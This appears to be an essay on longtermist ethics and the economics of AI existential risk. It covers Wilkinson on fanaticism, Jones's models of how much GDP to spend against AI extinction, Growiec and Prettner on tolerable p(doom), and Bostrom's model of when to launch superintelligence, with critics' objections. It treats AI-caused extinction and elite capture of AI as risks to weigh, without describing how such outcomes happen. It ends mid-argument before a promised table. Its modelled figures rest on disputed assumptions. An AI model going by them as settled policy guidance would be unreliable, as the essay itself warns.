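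Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, adapts an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that applies to any way of avoiding fanaticism. We start with a guaranteed prize and exchange it for a 99.9% chance of a prize larger by as much as we like. We then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the probability by 0.999 and making the prize vastly larger. After about 46,000 exchanges, the probability is 10⁻²⁰. If every exchange is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last gamble is better than the guaranteed prize. Someone who rejects this result has to say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Wilkinson calls this "Timidity" and considers it absurd.

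Neither side can avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Timidity is easier to accept if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. But then the value of future lives depends on how many happy people have already lived. If we learned that ancient Egypt had been much more populous and prosperous than we thought, we might have less reason to prevent extinction, even though we cannot change the past. A utilitarian who counts every life in full must reject this. Tarsney proposes a different rule, which sometimes lets people ignore small probabilities, depending on how uncertain they are about the value in the rest of the world. He finds that the rule probably still requires them to give priority to existential risk, but that other reasonable estimates would reverse this result.

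### Rejecting longtermism on moral grounds

Wilkinson argues that longtermism is harder to reject than many of its critics think. They say that it depends on utilitarianism, or on the belief that adding happy people makes the world better, and they think they can reject it without examining the size of the future or our power to change it. Wilkinson imagines a choice between benefiting everyone now alive for certain and taking at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of benefiting a much larger number of future people. If we succeed in benefiting the future, different people will be born than if we had not. The critics have to say that the second option is never better, however many future people there are and however great the benefit.

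He begins with a comparison that leaves out risk. In one outcome, a present person has a great life and two future people have lives that are merely okay. In the other, the present person has an okay life and two different future people have great lives. Anyone who denies that the second outcome is better must reject one of three principles:

1. It makes no difference to the value of an outcome who has which life, provided that the number of people and their levels of well-being stay the same.
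2. If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some of them and worse for none, it is better overall.
3. "Better than" is transitive.

The second outcome is, by the first principle, exactly as good as a third in which the original three people exist and two of them, including the present person, have great lives. This third outcome is better than the first by the second principle, because one of the future people gains and nobody loses. The second outcome is therefore better than the first, by transitivity.

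Critics who hold a person-affecting view will reject the first principle, since they think it matters who already exists. Wilkinson therefore shows that a similar problem arises without that principle. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with three people, and each pair of outcomes has one person in common.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Someone who exists only in this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
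| A | great | – | okay | okay |
| B | okay | great | – | great |
| C | – | okay | great | okay |

If we judge each pair by the interests of the person who exists in both, A is better than B for Ann, B is better than C for Ben, and C is better than A for Cal, so the ranking is circular. Calling all three equally good does not help, because if we then give a great life to the person who exists only in A, A becomes better than before, and so better than C, even though C is better for Cal. This is the kind of verdict the critic wanted to avoid. He could instead say that some outcomes with equal numbers of people cannot be compared.

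If Ann is the only one of them alive, the simplest person-affecting view avoids the circle by counting only her. But this means rejecting Wilkinson's second principle, which he takes to apply no matter when people live. On this view, Ben's interests would count if he lived an equally good life now instead of in three centuries. Pure time preference similarly conflicts with the principle, because it implies that an outcome is worse if the same lives take place later, even if they are just as good for the people who live them.

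Wilkinson then brings back risk, arguing that anyone who accepts that the better future can outweigh the better present must either accept Timidity or agree that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sufficiently good future can outweigh a certain benefit to the present. He also argues from each person's own prospects. Suppose the same people will exist whatever happens, and each future person can have either a great life for certain or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic one, with an okay life otherwise. If a fantastic life is good enough, the gamble is better in expectation for every future person and no worse for anyone alive now, so it is hard to deny that it is better overall.

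These comparisons keep the number of future people fixed, whereas preventing extinction increases it. Wilkinson extends most of his results to such cases by adding the principle that one more person with an excellent life does not make an outcome worse. This is weaker than the impersonal view Bostrom needs, on which that life would make the outcome better. But the principle helps only if there will be future people anyway whose lives we can improve, so it does not show that preventing their existence would be a loss.

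Wilkinson thinks the combined drawbacks of rejecting longtermism on moral grounds are too great, but he does not conclude that longtermism is true. Critics can still argue, as Thorstad does, that the future will probably be short, or that we have no good way of improving it. A utilitarian already accepts the principles about who counts, so she has only these questions of fact to settle.

### Whether the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is too small

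People who worry about AI do not generally think that the danger is minuscule. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks by 2100 is far above any plausible cut-off for rounding probabilities down to zero. Such rounding would also give a government no reason to ignore a programme that lowered the risk from AI by a whole percentage point, from 10% to 9%.

A single donor's contribution is much less likely to make a difference. According to the blog post *against longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill supposed in an early version of their paper that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If each dollar does equal good, a donor who gives $1 million lowers the risk by one in a hundred million. A cut-off of one in a million excludes her gift only if it applies to the probability that the gift makes the difference. If it applies instead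 to the probability of each outcome, she can count the difference in full, because the gift might change the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.999999%, neither of which is small.

Ignoring that difference would be hard to defend. A voter in a large country may have only a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, but most people would accept that the result matters enough to give her some reason to vote. A thousand donors giving $1 million each would also achieve the full effect of the billion-dollar programme, so a rule under which each of them should give nothing would repeat the mistake of the 100,000 donors.

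The donor may not need an enormous future either. If the population stays at eight billion, people live a total of eight billion years of life each year. Lowering the risk of imminent extinction by one in a hundred million therefore saves an expected 80 years of life for every year that humanity would last if it survived. The next table shows how long humanity would have to last for a gift of $1 million to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, counting every year of life as healthy. The first estimate is Benjamin Todd's suggestion, cited by Tarsney, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

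| Estimate | Fall in extinction risk per $1 million | Time humanity would have to last |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 1 in 10 million | 12.5 years |
| Greaves and MacAskill, early version, for AI | 1 in 100 million | 125 years |
| Tarsney's lower limit | 2 in 100 trillion | 62.5 million years |

On the first estimate, nearly all the benefit the donor needs would go to people already alive. On the second, she has to count people born in the next century or so, but not simulated minds or people in distant galaxies. Tarsney's figure is the only one that makes her decision depend on whether humanity has a real chance of lasting tens of millions of years or settling space.

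As with the slowdown, no record of past results supports these estimates, and Tarsney warns readers not to take his own comparison figures too seriously. A sceptic can therefore doubt that the money would lower the risk by even one in a hundred million, which is a better objection than the charge of fanaticism. She can raise it even if she accepts that AI might well cause extinction and that the loss would be enormous.

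## Jones's calculation: spending on AI risk with no weight on future generations

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million when they assess safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure to extinction caused by AI, and its main calculation gives no weight to anyone not yet born.

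Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a rough estimate. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $86,000). If the danger will arrive within twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year over that period comes to nearly the same amount. He adds that Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it.

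### The model

In Jones's model, a single danger arrives at the end of a period of T years. During the period, people spend a fraction s of their income on prevention and consume the rest. If humanity survives, they live out their remaining years. The risk of extinction is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αs),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. People should spend up to the point where another dollar does as much good through prevention as through consumption. This gives Jones's equation (6), which with income set to 1 is

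e^(αs) = αφδ₀ × βV × (1 − s)^η.

V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and β discounts it for the wait until the danger arrives. The last factor accounts for people losing more from giving up another dollar when they have already given up a lot of consumption. Its η is the same as in the Ramsey rule.

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which spending could remove up to half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives in ten years, the discount rate is 1% a year, and η is 2. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces V to 135. The right-hand side is then about 4.2 × (1 − s)², which equals the left-hand side when s is 0.158. On this calculation, people should spend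 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value | Optimal share of GDP | Higher value | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
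| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Making prevention more effective reduces the optimal share from 15.8% to 12.5%, because it takes less money to remove most of the removable risk. But if prevention is too ineffective, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones notes that the optimal amount falls to zero if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is cut to a fifth of its baseline value.

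He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Charging for all ten years

Jones's equation appears to leave out most of the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person. The spending looks worthwhile in the equation because the equation includes the protection from ten years of spending but, in effect, the cost of only one. A figure in the slides that Jones presented in August 2025 leads to the same conclusion. He says that, at the baseline,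 spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person and costs $86,000.

Jones does not make this adjustment. Counting the cost of all ten years would divide the right-hand side of the equation by ten, so the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is somewhat above 2%. At a risk of 5%, people should spend about 8% of GDP a year, and at 10% about 16%. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

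Jones's main conclusion, that concern for present people is enough to justify large spending, may still be right, but only if the risk is higher or prevention is cheaper than in his baseline.

### Near and distant dangers

We can test the effect of discounting by solving Jones's equation again at other discount rates. We change only β and keep the value of life at $10 million, since that figure already reflects how people weigh their own later years. The next table gives the results for Jones's danger in ten years and for a danger in a hundred years. For the later danger, we assume that spending this decade would reduce it by just as much and that the people alive then count as present people do. Only the 15.8% is Jones's own figure.

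| Discount rate per year | Optimal share of GDP, danger in 10 years | Optimal share of GDP, danger in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| 3% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 7% | 9.1% | 0% |

These shares apply to a 1% risk in the equation as Jones wrote it, or to a 10% risk if we count all ten years of spending. In both cases, a discount rate of 7% still leaves more than half of the spending on a danger ten years away. If the danger is a century away, any rate above about 1.5% reduces the spending to zero.

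Under Jones's selfish assumption, which gives no weight to future generations, the distant danger would justify almost no spending at any discount rate, because hardly anyone alive today would still be alive when it arrived. Saving present lives therefore justifies prevention only for dangers that are likely to arrive within a few decades, as many people expect of AI.

### Faster growth or survival

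In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, so it is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times consumption. The value of a year of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, and η determines how fast. If η is 1, it does not reach ten times consumption until consumption has grown 55-fold, so people should use AI for 40 years and accept a total risk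 of about one in three. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at all under either value of η.

The discount rate does not affect these answers. Extinction would take away all of people's future years and growth would improve all of them, so discounting reduces the loss and the gain in the same proportion.

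In Jones's second model, there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and growth then rises from 2% a year to 10%. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and the possibility that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
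|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is above 1, the well-being a person can get from consumption has a limit, however rich she becomes. If η is 2 or 3, Americans are already fairly close to that limit, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk of death.

This limit does not apply to longer lives. In the model, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of future well-being by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%. At a constant level of well-being, the future is then worth about 67 years instead of 50, so it would be worth taking a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives alone.

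The discount rate has a much smaller effect than η in most of these cases. With infinite consumption, no change in the death rate and η at 2, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of 4.8% if the combined rate is 1% a year and 9.5% if it is 4%. But when AI also extends lives, a very low discount rate greatly raises the acceptable risk, to about 91% in one of Jones's examples, even with η at 3.

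That result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. He also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Without discounting, a utilitarian would then accept a risk of up to 50%. If the earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not rise. A utilitarian who takes the impersonal view would then have much less reason to gamble on longer lives than people who hope to live longer themselves.

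Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, which is the subject of a model that Bostrom published in 2026.

### The risk a planner would tolerate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question for a planner who counts the whole future. "P(doom)" informally means the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. In their main example, the discount rate is 3%, and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year once AI can do all human work and takes over the main decisions. If the only danger is immediate extinction, the planner would accept a 45% risk with η at 1, but only 0.28% with η at 1.5 and about 0.001% with η at 2. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% lowers the acceptable risk from 69% to 34% with η at 1, but barely changes it with η at 1.5, where it goes from 0.22% to 0.28%.

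The lowest figures rest on an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner treat living at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times yearly consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper. If we use Jones's value and keep the other assumptions of the main example, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The planner's caution therefore depends on both η and how much people value their lives today.

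The discount rate matters much more when Growiec and Prettner postpone the danger. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth if extinction were at least 613 years away at a 1% discount rate, 196 years at 3%, or 118 years at 5%.

They also estimate how much the planner would pay every year to make AI safe, with η at 1 and growth at 30%.

| Discount rate per year | Share of consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction | Share of consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years |
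|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 3% | 87% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 27% |

These shares are less extreme than they sound, because consumption would be growing at 30% a year. People who gave up 87% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. The figures are of little use in deciding what a government should spend before any such growth begins.

η matters a great deal, but the evidence about it conflicts. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of how people behave towards risk and saving, most of which put η above 1. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites research on how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which implies that η is between 0.3 and 0.8. If η is that low, the well-being people can get from consumption has no limit, and Jones's earlier models favour accepting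 very large risks for faster growth.

### What longtermism would add

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a more general case for prevention in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which gives no weight to future generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. A government can reach this conclusion without accepting longtermism or persuading voters to accept it.

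According to Shulman and Thornley, the longtermist argument goes too far for a democratic government to use, since it would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much. On this view, only longtermism can justify spending beyond what present people would find worthwhile for their own sake.

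In one variation of his model, Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. This is a tiny fraction of the future that Bostrom had in mind, but it raises the optimal share from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The change matters more if we count the cost of all ten years of spending. At a 1% risk, people who care only about themselves should then spend nothing, while those who also care about this future population should spend about 5% of GDP a year.

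Saving people alive today may therefore be enough to justify cheap measures against a large risk, but not expensive measures against a small one. A strict utilitarian and a selfish voter can agree on the cheap measures without settling how much future people matter.

### Pricing everyone's death at once

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks to individuals, who can expect their families and the rest of the world to outlive them. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying alone might well pay more to avoid the same chance of dying with her children and everyone else. Jones acknowledges that his earlier models count a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would regard the chance of extinction as worse.

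The impersonal view supports spending on AI risk because, for a utilitarian who expects future lives to be good, the total value of present lives is only a lower limit on the loss from extinction.

The figure of $10 million a life may also be too high when the risk is large. It implies that avoiding a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million, which most people could not pay. Jones's equation partly allows for this, since each further dollar is harder to give up. The problem is less serious for a programme that costs each person a few hundred dollars and slightly lowers the risk, because the $10 million comes from choices much closer to that one.

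### How much the money would achieve

Jones has no data on how effectively spending would reduce the risk from AI, so he tries a wide range of values. Lashkari objects that it is unclear what the money would buy. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops, so it may be impossible to choose the level of safety spending separately from the speed of development. For example, spending money on checking systems before their release might also delay their benefits.

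In his slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme has to save 10,000 lives in expectation to be worth the money. Among 340 million Americans, this means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. At Jones's baseline, the money would lower it by only about 0.001 points. On Benjamin Todd's suggestion, which Tarsney used for comparison, it would lower the risk by one percentage point, about 900 times as much as at Jones's baseline.

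By contrast, discounting at 7% a year for ten years would only double the reduction in risk the programme needs to achieve. Whether to fund it depends far more on how much the money can reduce the risk than on how we discount. Counting the lives of people in other countries would also make the programme easier to justify, even if we valued each of those lives much less.

### How high the risk is

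Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Lashkari warns that such answers can be biased, for example by overconfidence or by how the survey frames a question. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who thought that many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people already worried about extinction. Growiec and Prettner report a much lower estimate of 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

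The disagreement about the risk matters if we count the cost of all ten years of Jones's spending. With his other baseline values, people should spend about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5% and nothing if it is 0.38%. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely should use their average, about 2.7%, because the expected number of lives saved is proportional to the risk. She would then spend a little over 1% of GDP a year, without giving any weight to future generations.

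## Bostrom's 2026 model: when to launch superintelligence

Jones asks how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI, but in his models they cannot wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long they should wait. He uses "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. In "Astronomical Waste" he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In the new paper he counts only people already alive, and under many assumptions he favours launching soon.

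Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence with the right goals to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether and when to have risky surgery, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

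### Now or never

Bostrom first considers a case where people must launch superintelligence today or never. He assumes that without it they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a risk x of failure, people who launch can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

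The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Pure time preference also lowers the highest acceptable risk. Someone with a constant yearly death rate m lives another 1/m years on average, so Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400. Discounting at a rate ρ has the same effect as adding ρ to the death rate, so the discounted value of a life is 1/(m + ρ). At 3% a year, the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 years to 32.6. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, it is about 72%. We calculated these two percentages ourselves, but they agree with Bostrom's tables. At a 3% discount rate and with no prospect of making AI safer, people in his model should launch if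 the risk is 20% and never launch if it is 50%.

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the extra years are centuries away. Sidgwick first stated his principle of impartiality for a single life, so he would have rejected this discount and kept the 97% figure.

### Waiting for safer AI

In the full model, people can choose any launch date. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while one person in 40 dies each year from ordinary causes. The expected value of launching after t years is

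(1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)) ÷ (m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ (m₁ + ρ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The first term is the value of life before the launch and the second is the value of life after it.

Suppose the risk is 20% today, research lowers it by 10% a year, and nobody discounts. At the start, the added safety from waiting is worth 29.5 years of life per person for each year of delay. People also live through that year, which brings the gain to 30.5 years. But one in 40 people will die during the year, before the launch, and miss an expected 1,120 years, an average loss of 28 years per person. Waiting is therefore slightly better at first. As the risk falls, further delay removes less of it, and after eight months waiting is no longer worthwhile.

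The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the case where life after the launch is longer but no better.

| Risk today | Fall in risk per year | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
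| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is fast, a few years are enough to remove most of the danger. When it is very slow, many people would die waiting for a small improvement, so launching early is better unless the risk is very high. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly.

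### Why discounting can delay the launch or hasten it

The next table shows the value of waiting one more year at the start, when the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. We calculated the figures from Bostrom's formula and give them in years of present life per person.

| Effect of waiting | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a safer launch | 29.5 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
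| Gain from the extra year of present life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from deaths before the launch | 28 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Loss from postponing life after the launch | 0 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Net effect | +2.5 | +0.26 | −0.49 |

Discounting favours waiting to launch. A year's delay gives people another year of present life. Without discounting, that year hardly matters beside the later life they could have, and postponing the later life loses nothing in itself, since anyone who survives until the launch still has 1,400 years ahead if it succeeds. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth only about 33, and the extra year of present life becomes the largest gain from waiting. Postponing the later life then reduces its value, but by less than the year gained, partly because the launch might fail and people would never have that later life.

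If life after the launch is twice as good, each year of waiting replaces a better year with a worse one. Impatient people dislike this, so they should launch at once, whereas people who don't discount should still wait about six months. Bostrom points out this reversal, and the table below shows it for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. Eight of the delays in the table are his, and the other four come from his formula.

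| Discount rate per year | Later life no better | Later life twice as good | Later life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Whether discounting hastens the launch depends on how much better later life will be and how fast AI is becoming safer. Bostrom gives no general threshold, but his formula implies that discounting hastens the launch if later life is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life now. This threshold is 1.23 times if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 3.4 times if it falls by 1%. In the 1% case, discounting therefore delays the launch if later life is only twice as good. For example, if the risk starts at 80%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 22 years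 to 31.

### A pause just before the launch

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after superintelligence becomes available, when researchers can study the finished system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. He assumes a 3% discount rate, some aversion to gambling with one's remaining years, and that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life before it.

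If the initial risk in this scenario is 20%, people should pause for about nine months once the system is ready, and if it is 50%, for 1.3 years. In both cases it would be even better, if possible, to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would bring the launch forward by about four and a half years at 20% risk and five years at 50%.

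Bostrom's reasons for expecting a burst of progress are plausible, but he has no measurements of how large it would be. The advice to hurry at first depends on that size, because people who hurry give up years of slower research in exchange for the burst. The advice also requires that someone will be able to pause once the system is ready. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors, but he notes that such leads now last only a few months. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but it might push development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

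### Giving everyone the same death rate

The best launch date differs from person to person. As Bostrom notes, people who are old or ill may not survive a long delay, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Both groups should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people should. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

His main tables, however, give everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it means 2.5% of people die each year, whereas the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model therefore greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

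Suppose instead that people's ages are evenly spread between 0 and 80, and that everyone dies at 80 unless a launch succeeds first. They still have 40 years left on average, but only 1.25% of the present population dies each year. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and no discounting, the best delay is then about six years instead of eight months. This is our own simplified calculation, but it suggests that Bostrom's shortest delays depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate.

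### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom does not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis too, but left it out because the paper was already very long, and he warned that he might never write it. He also left out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

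The best launch date is much later if existing people care even moderately about future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for selfish people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice would wait 11 years. By then, according to Bostrom's formula, the risk would have dropped to about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months. The loss would be uneven, because at the model's death rate about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

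### Objections and replies

Most critics accept Bostrom's arithmetic but object to what he chose to count. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he had postponed. This is a large concession, because his model then omits something many existing people care about as well as the interests of the unborn.

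The commenter habryka objected that the choice of ethical view settles the answer in advance. If only existing people matter, and only AI can make them live for centuries, then of course they should accept enormous risks. He added that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought almost all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, although on the simplest person-affecting view it would be no loss.

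Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia, so the person-affecting view describes their behaviour less badly than the impersonal one does. He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some influence alongside other moral views, and that philosophers often learn something by working out what one view implies. A government may reasonably care more about its present citizens, but the infertility example shows that nearly everyone gives later generations some weight. The reader's calculation suggests that even a modest weight can lengthen the delay from months to years.

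Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is less willing to treat the paper as an exercise. He considers the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere result of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late. He fears what would happen if policymakers took the paper literally. Bostrom had already conceded to Kulveit that people might misuse it in this way, and said he was not good at keeping his work "on message".

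Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk that AI will kill everyone in exchange for living to be a thousand. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the final decision, which an analysis can inform. This answers the charge that Bostrom wants to decide for other people. But a patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

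Another objection is that death is not the worst possible outcome. A commenter called cousin_it worried that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The paper does not include such outcomes. If a failed launch left everyone alive for 1,400 years, in lives as bad as ordinary lives are good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to about 49%.

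Other readers asked why people should rely on superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer wait because fewer people would die in the meantime. But he thought medical progress had been slow so far and few people would agree to be frozen. His paper considers a sharp fall in death rates before the launch. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best delay then exceeds 30 years in some cases.

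### Discounting as an argument against long delays

Some people who accept that the far future matters greatly still argue against a long pause in AI, on the grounds that even a small amount of discounting weakens the case for it. They say it would be unreasonable to delay a cure for cancer by ten years for a very slight and speculative reduction in the risk of extinction, and that the same is true of AI. They add that predictions become less reliable the further ahead we look, so even someone who rejects pure time preference should not postpone clear benefits without strong evidence that the delay would help.

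Discounting has the opposite effect in Bostrom's main result because the two arguments concern different people. It weakens the case for hurrying in his model, where the most distant benefits are the extra centuries that existing people gain from a launch. If we count future generations, the most distant benefits are the lives that a safer launch would protect, so discounting weakens the case for waiting. A successful launch might also lead to a far larger and happier population, which makes this an extreme version of the case in which later life is much better.

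We can compare the two by adapting Bostrom's formula. Suppose the future after a successful launch is so valuable that the years before it hardly count, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until a launch removes them. The risk from AI is again 20% and falls by 10% a year. Only the first and last delays in the middle column are Bostrom's own.

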